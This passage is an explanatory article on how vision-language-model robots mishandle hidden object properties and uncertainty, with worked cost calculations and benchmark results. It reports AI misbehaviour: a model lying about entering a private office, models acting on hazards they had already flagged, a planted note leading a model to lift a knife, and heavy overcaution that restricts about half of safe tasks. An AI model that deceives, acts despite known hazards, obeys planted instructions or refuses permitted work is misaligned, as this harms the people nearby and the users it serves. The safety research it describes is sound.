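| Grip | The gripper uses its default force | A slip sensor in the fingers |
| Motion | The arm moves at normal speed | Torque readings from the joints |

The planner often receives the VLM's answer but not its uncertainty. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) explains that many systems ask a VLM true-or-false questions about the scene and pass only the answers to the planner. If the VLM gives "the pot is empty" a probability of 70%, the planner receives the same fact as it would at 99%. In one of the paper's examples, a radio stood behind the robot's gripper, the VLM concluded that the robot was holding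 a book, and the robot planned a trip to the bookshelf.

Their own system keeps the probabilities. It collects the most likely states of the scene until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, then looks for a plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 95%, the plan would have to work for both a full pot and an empty one, while at 60% the robot would plan only for an empty pot.

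Keeping the probabilities doesn't help if the robot counts the same evidence repeatedly. Azran and colleagues update the belief after each image, which is equivalent to:

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the VLM gives after seeing the new image. If the robot's belief that the pot is empty starts at 50% and it takes five nearly identical side views, each giving 70%, that belief rises to 98.6%. The VLM can also answer "null", which leaves the belief unchanged, but only if it detects that the inside of the pot isn't visible. Otherwise it may repeat the same mistake every time, as VLMaterial's VLM did with a plastic cup.

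The wording of a description can also mislead a planner. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six VLMs on instructions that sounded harmless but were dangerous because of something in the scene. In one task, a mug was only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it would damage the screen. Models controlling a robot from a text log, which described the mug as "on the screen", made this mistake in 50 of 60 runs. With camera images, they made it in 30 of 60. But when the task was to light a candle under a curtain, the log stated how close the curtain was, and models acted unsafely in fewer runs with the log (14) than with the camera (30).

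If a robot wrongly describes a pot as empty, carrying it over a laptop is a reasonable plan given that description. Planners also make their own mistakes. *SafetyALFRED* includes cases in which a model located the object that made a microwave dangerous and still suggested turning the microwave on. In Cui, Zhao and colleagues' *EmbodiSafety* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete safety decision right for 56% of single scenes and 62% of longer sequences.

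### Two checks with one camera

A safety checker that relies on the label "empty pot" has no basis for flagging a hazard. If it uses the image instead, it still can't detect the water, and it may misinterpret what is visible. *Guardian* (2025) describes a VLM that checks robots' plans and movements. In one case it recognised that a pot had moved to the right burner, but not that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

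Suppose the robot's VLM takes 200 of every 1,000 full pots for empty, and a second check misses full pots equally often. Either can stop the robot. For two checks, a formula from *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) becomes:

chance that both miss = (1 − ρ) × p² + ρ × p

Here p is each check's miss rate, 0.2, and ρ is the correlation between the checks' errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checks always fail together. The correlations in this table are invented.

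| Second check | ρ | Full pots that both miss | Errors the second check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Same camera, different model | 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| Same camera, same model | 0.8 | 168 | 32 |

The independent check catches five times as many errors as the one that shares a camera and model, although the two are equally accurate on their own. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, note that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes if it were right 99% of the time. At the rates in the table, the shared check would miss 84 of those mistakes and the independent one would miss 20.

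Using a different model for the second check helps, but it may help less each year. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models judge a teammate from a transcript. Copies of Claude Opus all misread the teammate in 9.0% of cases, while a mix of four Claude models all did so in 7.5%, even though the mixed models were less accurate individually. Mixing removed the errors specific to one model but not those caused by the difficulty of the case.

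These studies didn't test models on the contents of pots. The correlation could be even higher for a hidden property, because every model receives an image that doesn't show the water. Weighing the pot would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the image.

### Grip and motion

As with the cup in the section on mass, a default grip that holds the empty pot may let the full one slip.

Even if the grip holds, the robot may spill the water by moving too fast. When a pot accelerates steadily sideways, the water's surface tilts, and at the edge it rises by:

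rise = radius of pot × acceleration / g

If the pot is 24 cm across and 10 cm deep, three litres of water fill it to about 3.4 cm below the rim. An acceleration of 3 m/s² raises the water at one edge by 3.7 cm, so it spills. At 1 m/s² the rise is 1.2 cm, and although a sudden start can roughly double that, the water would still stay in the pot.

When the robot lifts the pot, the load on the arm's joints is evidence that the description is wrong. If the pot is half a metre from a joint, the water adds about 15 newton-metres of torque. An ordinary position controller drives the motors harder to keep the arm on its planned path. Unless an engineer has programmed the robot to compare the measured weight with the expected one, the planner gets no signal that the pot is too heavy to be empty. Most of the VLAs in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* also didn't adapt when an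 object's mass changed.

### Safe in text, unsafe in simulation

A safety test that describes the scene correctly in words skips the stages where the error about the pot begins. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and were much less safe.

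Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The denials were failures of honesty, which a better camera wouldn't fix. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the rates don't show how often these failures would occur in real homes.

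Alt found that a model can also act unsafely when it has the facts. He ran eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in six settings, from answering a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm. The model's input always contained the clue to the hazard, for example in a label or a laboratory record. The share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

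The increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, DeepSeek noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its report, but it still poured the bleach.

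Missed hazards were more common when the model controlled a robot step by step. In those runs, the model took 32% of its unsafe actions without mentioning the hazard, compared with 3% when it gave a single answer. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the classifier's input included only what the model had written up to the unsafe step.

Alt suggests that a monitor check each pouring or placing action against the records. That could stop DeepSeek from mixing the chemicals, but it wouldn't help with the pot unless a record listed the pot as full. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) scores hazard judgements, plans and execution separately, and also checks whether a model acts unsafely after recognising a hazard. This would help an engineer identify which of these problems a robot has.

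### RoboRisk and LEASH

RoboRisk, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues released in November 2026 with their safety system LEASH, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm, all closed-loop. The simulated tasks involve several kinds of danger:

| Source of danger | Simulated tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An object's property or state | 31 | Putting metal in a microwave |
| A sharp or heavy object near a person | 12 | Moving a knife past a forearm |
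| An item unsafe for a child | 12 | Putting a plastic bag in a crib |
| A person or pet that appears during the task | 15 | A cat jumping into the laundry basket |
| A medication limit or an allergy | 10 | Giving a second sleeping pill |
| A harmful instruction planted in the scene | 12 | A note asking for the knife |

Zhu and colleagues classify 29 of the tasks as harmful requests, but in 17 of these the harm depends on a property or state of the objects. "Put the item on the left into the water on the right" is dangerous only because the item is a phone or another electronic device. By contrast, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) describes failures that don't require the model to misjudge any object. Models that refused a harmful request in text didn't always refuse it when controlling a robot. In RoboRisk, planted instructions led to harm in only one of 144 simulated runs without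 LEASH, when GPT-6.1 Sol followed a message on a tablet and lifted a knife.

LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy and adds three checks. The task gate reviews the request, the action gate reviews each proposed action, and the commit gate runs just before the robot pours or opens its gripper. A fast model called Jev scores the safety of each step, and LEASH blocks steps with low scores. When it blocks an action, the planner has to propose another or stop. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, this made the average run only 1.7% longer.

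The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that ended in harm, including near misses such as carrying a drink over a laptop.

| Planner (2026) | All tasks | All tasks, LEASH | Hazards during execution | Hazards during execution, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 17.8 |

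The last two columns cover the 15 tasks in which a person or pet appears, with 45 runs per planner. Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in eight of these runs without LEASH and nine with it, so LEASH didn't help. These tasks mainly test whether a robot reacts to something new in view, so they provide little evidence about whether it would correct a belief about a pot's contents.

Tasks that depend on physical properties seem to be harder. In one group of 21 tasks, the robot must find a safe way to do something acceptable. Zhu and colleagues report separate results for the 12 that involve sharp or heavy objects near a person, and subtracting these gives results for the other nine, which involve carrying liquids past electronics or paper and putting down hot tools. Without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 17 of 27 runs (63%) on the nine tasks and 3 of 36 (8%) on the 12. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 24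 of 27 (89%) and 9 of 36 (25%). With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm on any of the 21 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 4 of 63 runs.

Much of this improvement may come from the policy, which forbids the planner to carry open liquids over things that must stay dry, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy and the gates separately. The task gate blocked only about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. The action gate's accuracy was above 99.9% with these two planners, but that figure covers only actions the gate approved, so it doesn't show how many dangerous ones the gate stopped.

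On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each caused harm in two to five of 13 runs without LEASH and in none with it. No harm in 13 runs is still consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in five runs with LEASH, down from ten without it. With or without LEASH, no planner safely completed the two tasks that involved moving a blade near a person's hand.

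LEASH might not catch the mistake about the pot because Jev, though a different model from the planner, judges from the same cameras. The policy forbids inventing certainty when essential evidence is missing, and it includes a warning that a recently heated object may be hot without glowing or steaming. Those rules help only if a model recognises that it can't see into the pot or remembers that the pot was on the heat. If both models judge the pot to be empty, the rule about open liquids doesn't seem to apply, and the commit gate doesn't monitor the pot while the arm is carrying it. An engineer could make the action gate more independent by having the robot lift the pot slightly and giving the gate the measured weight before it approves the rest of the movement.

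## How should a robot act when it is unsure of a property?

A robot that can't tell whether a pan is hot can sometimes act without finding out. It has to judge whether the risk justifies a precaution, and whether an easy check could change that decision. The calculation is simple, but it needs probabilities that vision-language models don't yet provide reliably. In a November 2026 test, the best model wrongly went ahead in 4.6% of the cases that required caution and restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks.

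### When a precaution pays

A robot should take a precaution when:

probability of the hazard × loss without the precaution > cost of the precaution

Suppose a pan has a 5% chance of being hot. On a common scale of harm and inconvenience, handing someone a hot pan rates 1,000, and letting the pan stand until it is certainly cool rates 10. Handing it over at once has an expected harm of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, so the robot should wait. Waiting is better whenever the chance is above 10 / 1,000, or 1%, so the robot doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 40%.

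Now give the robot a heat sensor that costs 1 to use, detects 98% of hot pans and falsely alarms on 5% of cool ones. The robot waits only if the sensor gives an alarm. This is what happens with 1,000 pans:

| Item | Pans | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Waiting for a hot pan | 49 | 10 | 490 |
| Waiting after a false alarm | 47.5 | 10 | 475 |
| Handing over a hot pan the sensor missed | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
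| Total | | | 2,965 |

The expected loss falls from 10 per pan to about 3. If the sensor does not trigger, the chance that the pan is hot is about 0.1%, well below the break-even point.

With these penalties, the sensor has to detect at least about 84% of hot pans to be worth using. A thermal camera might not reach that rate with polished steel. If it detected only half, a robot that assumed a pan was cool whenever the camera didn't flag it as hot would incur an average penalty of about 27 per pan, more than if it had always waited.

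*Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of how robots choose what to observe, adds that a view can seem informative but be unreachable or unsafe. Before checking a property, a robot therefore also has to weigh the danger of the check, which can be considerable for probes that touch the object.

### Asking the same model again

A robot could also ask its VLM a second time whether the pan is hot. This takes little extra computation, but it helps only if the second answer tends to be right when the first is wrong. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured this in *From Seeing to Reporting*, on a task in which models had to click the right item in a screenshot. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of its mistakes. A different, cheaper model caught 61%, though it also flagged more items overall.

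Suppose one pan in 20 is hot and a VLM misses 20% of hot pans. The expected loss is then 10 per pan, no better than always waiting. If the rates from the screenshot test applied to pans, asking the same VLM again would reduce the loss by 1.7 and asking the other model would reduce it by 6.1, before counting false alarms. The reductions would probably be smaller, because neither model can detect heat in a pan that looks the same hot and cold.

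When a model makes a mistake twice on the same question, it often gives the same wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six vision-language models follow paths in images and report a sequence of colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42–74% of cases. Longer reasoning may make this worse, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that longer reasoning makes a language model's wrong answers more consistent.

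Asking a different model may not give the robot an independent check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models from different companies gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging a model's confidence over several wordings of an instruction made it more accurate. Averaging reduces the influence of the wording, but it adds no evidence about a physical property such as the temperature of a pan.

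### Can a robot trust a model's confidence?

The expected-cost rule needs a well-calibrated probability. If a VLM gives each pan in a group a 0.5% chance of being hot, but 3% of them are hot, the robot skips a precaution that would have lowered the expected cost by 20 per pan. Checking calibration near the break-even point also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pans a model labels cool are actually hot, an engineer would have to test about 300 of them and find none hot.

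There is little direct evidence about calibration on physical properties. In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 estimate the height of a T-shaped block's centre of mass from photographs and state its uncertainty as a standard deviation.

| Position of a metal weight | GPT-5's estimate | Stated uncertainty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 4.0 cm above the middle | 1.4 cm | 6.1 cm above |
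| Near the bottom | 0.8 cm above the middle | 1.6 cm | 0.7 cm below |

Both errors are within 1.5 standard deviations, which is reasonable, but two cases are too few to show that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Wang and colleagues also tried using the spread of GPT-5's repeated answers as the uncertainty. This worked poorly because the model could give similar answers each time and still be wrong.

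Their robot then pushed the block and combined GPT-5's estimate with a second one based on how the block moved. It gave each estimate a weight of:

weight = 1 / uncertainty²

If pushing gave an estimate of 6.5 cm with an uncertainty of 0.7 cm, it would count four times as much as GPT-5's estimate of 4.0 cm, and the combined estimate would be 6.0 cm. With the metal weight near the top, the robot pushed the block accurately to its target in 57% of 21 trials when it combined the two estimates, compared with 5% using GPT-5's estimate alone and 14% using the pushing estimate alone. An imperfect confidence can still be useful if it lets a measurement outweigh the model's estimate.

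Confidence was less helpful in a system that relied only on images. *PhysGS* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 name the material of each part of an object from several views, and weighted each answer in proportion to the model's confidence. On 100 objects, combining the views this way reduced the average mass error from 9.7 kg to 9.2 kg, but the ratio score, which treats light and heavy objects alike, worsened from 0.56 to 0.54.

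Training a model to report better confidence doesn't fully solve the problem. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen models this way and found that most of their remaining confident mistakes came from misperceiving or inventing visual details. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning that came before the confidence score. Before the calibration training, an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence in what it had seen hardly changed in 64–73% of cases. After the training, it hardly changed in 70–79%. Such a model's confidence could match its accuracy on average, yet not drop when the evidence about a particular pan is poor.

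Adding raw sensor data to the prompt may not help either. In PhysCaP, Lin and colleagues gave a VLM the torque readings from a lift. Its average error in mass was 193 g, compared with 152 g from the photograph alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is safer for a program to convert the readings into a mass or a probability first.

### Asking a person for help

Conformal prediction lets a robot decide when to ask for help without assuming that its model is calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

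1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers run the model on 400 situations with known answers. In each, they record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. They sort these scores and choose a cut-off, q, that covers the share of cases they want to get right.
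5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

For a target of 85%, q is the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks.

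If the new situation comes from the same mix as the 400, then:

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 85%

This average holds over repeated draws of the 400 situations, and Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter so that it would very probably hold for their particular set. The guarantee holds even when the model is poorly calibrated, because a worse model leaves more options and so asks for help more often. With PaLM 2 (2023), KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials in an office kitchen. With GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested without running the robot, it asked in 86%.

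In the kitchen trials with PaLM 2, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time and completed the task 76% of the time. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%. A simpler method that added up the model's uncorrected probabilities needed help in 81% of trials to do as well as KnowNo. *CoFineLLM* (2025) later reduced requests for help by fine-tuning the language model to leave fewer options.

KnowNo assumes that the text description of the scene is correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden properties. If the description calls a metal bowl plastic, the robot can be certain of the wrong plan. Its guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out its plan and that the person answers correctly, but someone who has just walked into the kitchen may not know whether a pan is hot.

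Every failure also counts equally toward the guarantee. If 5% of pans are hot, a robot that handled every cool pan correctly and every hot one wrongly would succeed 95% of the time, exceeding an 85% target. An engineer could prevent this by calibrating on hot pans alone, so that "hot" remains among the options for at least 98% of them. That would take at least 49 hot pans similar to the ones in the robot's kitchen.

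Without a mechanism of this kind, models often answer questions they should decline. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions that a robot couldn't answer from what it had seen. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 43% of them, while people declined 91%. On questions that required physical interaction, such as what is inside a closed box, Gemini declined 61%, GPT-5 declined 25% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1%.

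Instructions in the prompt can make a model much more likely to hold back when it should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models 6,069 requests that a robot should not carry out as stated, for example because they were ambiguous or impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, holding back on 39%. Adding a policy and a few worked examples to the prompt raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18% to 94% on a subset of 1,000 requests. But a model that refused everything would score 100%, so this result doesn't show whether the prompted model would still carry out ordinary requests.

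### Planning for several possible scenes

For longer tasks, an engineer can describe the robot's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The robot keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state of the scene, and updates it after every action and observation. It then looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total cost:

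cost of a belief = lowest, over all actions, of [immediate cost + Σ P(observation) × cost of the updated belief]

In the pan example, checking costs 1. The check raises an alarm with probability 0.0965, in which case the robot waits, at a cost of 10. Otherwise, with probability 0.9035, it hands over the pan, at an expected cost of 1.1. The total expected cost is again about 3. The robot can use the same calculation to compare checking, waiting and asking, and to include a check that becomes useful only several steps later.

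POMDPs depend heavily on calibration because they multiply the robot's probabilities by penalties. They also require a model of how often each sensor errs and what each action does. The number of states grows quickly with the number of objects, since 20 objects that might each be hot or cool have about a million possible combinations.

Azran and colleagues keep planning manageable with a probability threshold, so the robot plans only for the most likely states. In simulated household tasks, their robot succeeded more often than one that planned from a single description of the scene.

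This shortcut can leave out rare hazards. If a pan is 95% likely to be cool and the threshold is 95%, "cool" alone meets the threshold and the robot makes no plan for a hot pan, even though ignoring that possibility has an expected loss of 50. The threshold would have to be 99% to match the 1% break-even point. Keeping every state whose probability times the loss from ignoring it exceeds the loss from preparing for it would be safer still.

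### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A low average cost can hide an occasional disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average cost over a chosen share of the worst cases. According to Chopra and colleagues, a system called STEP uses it to plan routes for robots over rough ground. For the pan, it gives:

| Policy | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 1% |
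|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the pan at once | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check, and wait after an alarm | 3 | 31 | 110 |
| Always wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Checking has the lowest average loss, but always waiting does best on both measures of the worst cases. The sensor misses a hot pan once in 1,000 times, but that case accounts for most of the 110.

A designer might reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid burns, since many small savings of time don't compensate the person who gets hurt. But the loss of 1,000 is already supposed to reflect how bad a burn is. If it does, using CVaR as well counts the severity twice. CVaR makes more sense when the designer doubts that figure or wants to limit the worst outcomes regardless of the average loss. CVaR also depends on the probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to estimate.

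### Treating a cord as live until tested

For some hazards, the robot should follow a fixed rule, such as treating every cord as live until tested, because the rule doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. Suppose an engineer assigns a loss of 100,000 to touching a live cord and 5 to unplugging it first. If the robot relied on probabilities, it should unplug the cord whenever the chance that it is live exceeds 0.005%. To verify that a VLM is wrong less often than that when it judges a cord dead, the engineer would need about 60,000 such judgements without one live cord among them.

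Many traditional planning programs make what Azran and colleagues describe as a closed-world assumption, treating any fact not known to be true as false. If the fact is "the cord is live", a robot that knows nothing about the cord will treat it as dead. An engineer can prevent this by storing the fact as "someone has tested the cord and found it dead", so that missing information makes the robot cautious.

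A cautious default still depends on someone having thought of the hazard and on a reliable test for when to lift the default. The test result should also expire, since somebody may plug a cord back in after the robot has checked it. The precaution also has to add little work. LEASH's warning that a recently heated object may still be hot adds little because it applies only to objects with a known reason for suspicion.

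### How much caution is too much?

Cui and colleagues tested this balance in EmbodiSafety, which gives a model six possible responses. The examples in this table are invented.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as requested | Putting a cold pan on a shelf |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Putting a hot pan in a crib |
| Clarify | The robot lacks necessary information | Fetching "the pan" when there are two |
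| Constrain | The task is safe under certain conditions | Moving a hot pan only by its handle |
| Recover | Something went wrong and the robot can fix it | Adjusting its grip on a slipping pan |
| Escalate | A person has to step in | Reporting that the oil has caught fire |

The 1,092 single-image tasks use only the first four responses. A complete decision requires the right response, the right reason and a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and 56.1% of its decisions were complete. It chose the right response in 72.6% of cases, so many of its failures came from the reason or the next step.

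Its errors were mostly overcautious. It wrongly proceeded in 4.6% of the cases that called for refusal, clarification or constraints, but restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe. Ambiguous tasks don't explain these restrictions, because experts who labelled a sample without seeing the answers accepted an alternative to "proceed" in only 4% of the safe cases.

About three-quarters of the benchmark's single-image tasks call for caution, a far higher share than a household robot would probably meet. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 tasks at home do, that each wrong decision to proceed costs 1,000, and that each needless restriction costs 10. The error rates would then have these consequences:

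| Model | Wrongly proceeds, per 1,000 tasks | Needlessly restricts, per 1,000 tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2.3 | 467 | 7,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 3.3 | 396 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.6 | 716 | 7,800 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 32 | 18 | 32,500 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with safety training | 3.5 | 165 | 5,200 |
| A robot that restricts every task | 0 | 950 | 9,500 |

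On these assumptions, even restricting every task would be much better than using the untrained Qwen model, because that model misses most hazards, though it rarely interferes with safe tasks. The safety-trained version does best. If a wrong decision to proceed cost more than about 2,500, Claude Opus 5.5 would do better, and at a high enough cost Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the best of the models. Which model is safest to use depends on how severe the harm is and how often hazards occur, so it can't be determined from a single error rate.

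The trained model's advantage also disappeared on sequences of images, where it restricted 72% of safe tasks. That figure comes from only 57 tasks, and all the images in EmbodiSafety are AI-generated, so the rates in a real home could be quite different.

A cost of 10 is also only a rough average for a needless restriction. Moving a cold pan by its handle causes almost no inconvenience, while refusing to cook dinner causes much more. The table also leaves out how people respond to frequent questions. With Claude Opus 5.5's error rates, the person would face roughly ten needless restrictions for every justified one, and might start approving requests without reading them. That would undermine KnowNo's guarantee, which relies on the person answering correctly, and might make the rare severe accident more likely.

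An engineer can avoid part of this trade-off by making precautions less disruptive. If the robot had heatproof fingertips and always set pans down on a trivet instead of handing them over, it could treat every pan as hot without delaying anyone. With a penalty of 0.1 per pan, the precaution would be worth taking whenever the chance of a hot pan exceeded 0.01%, and the robot could skip the heat sensor.
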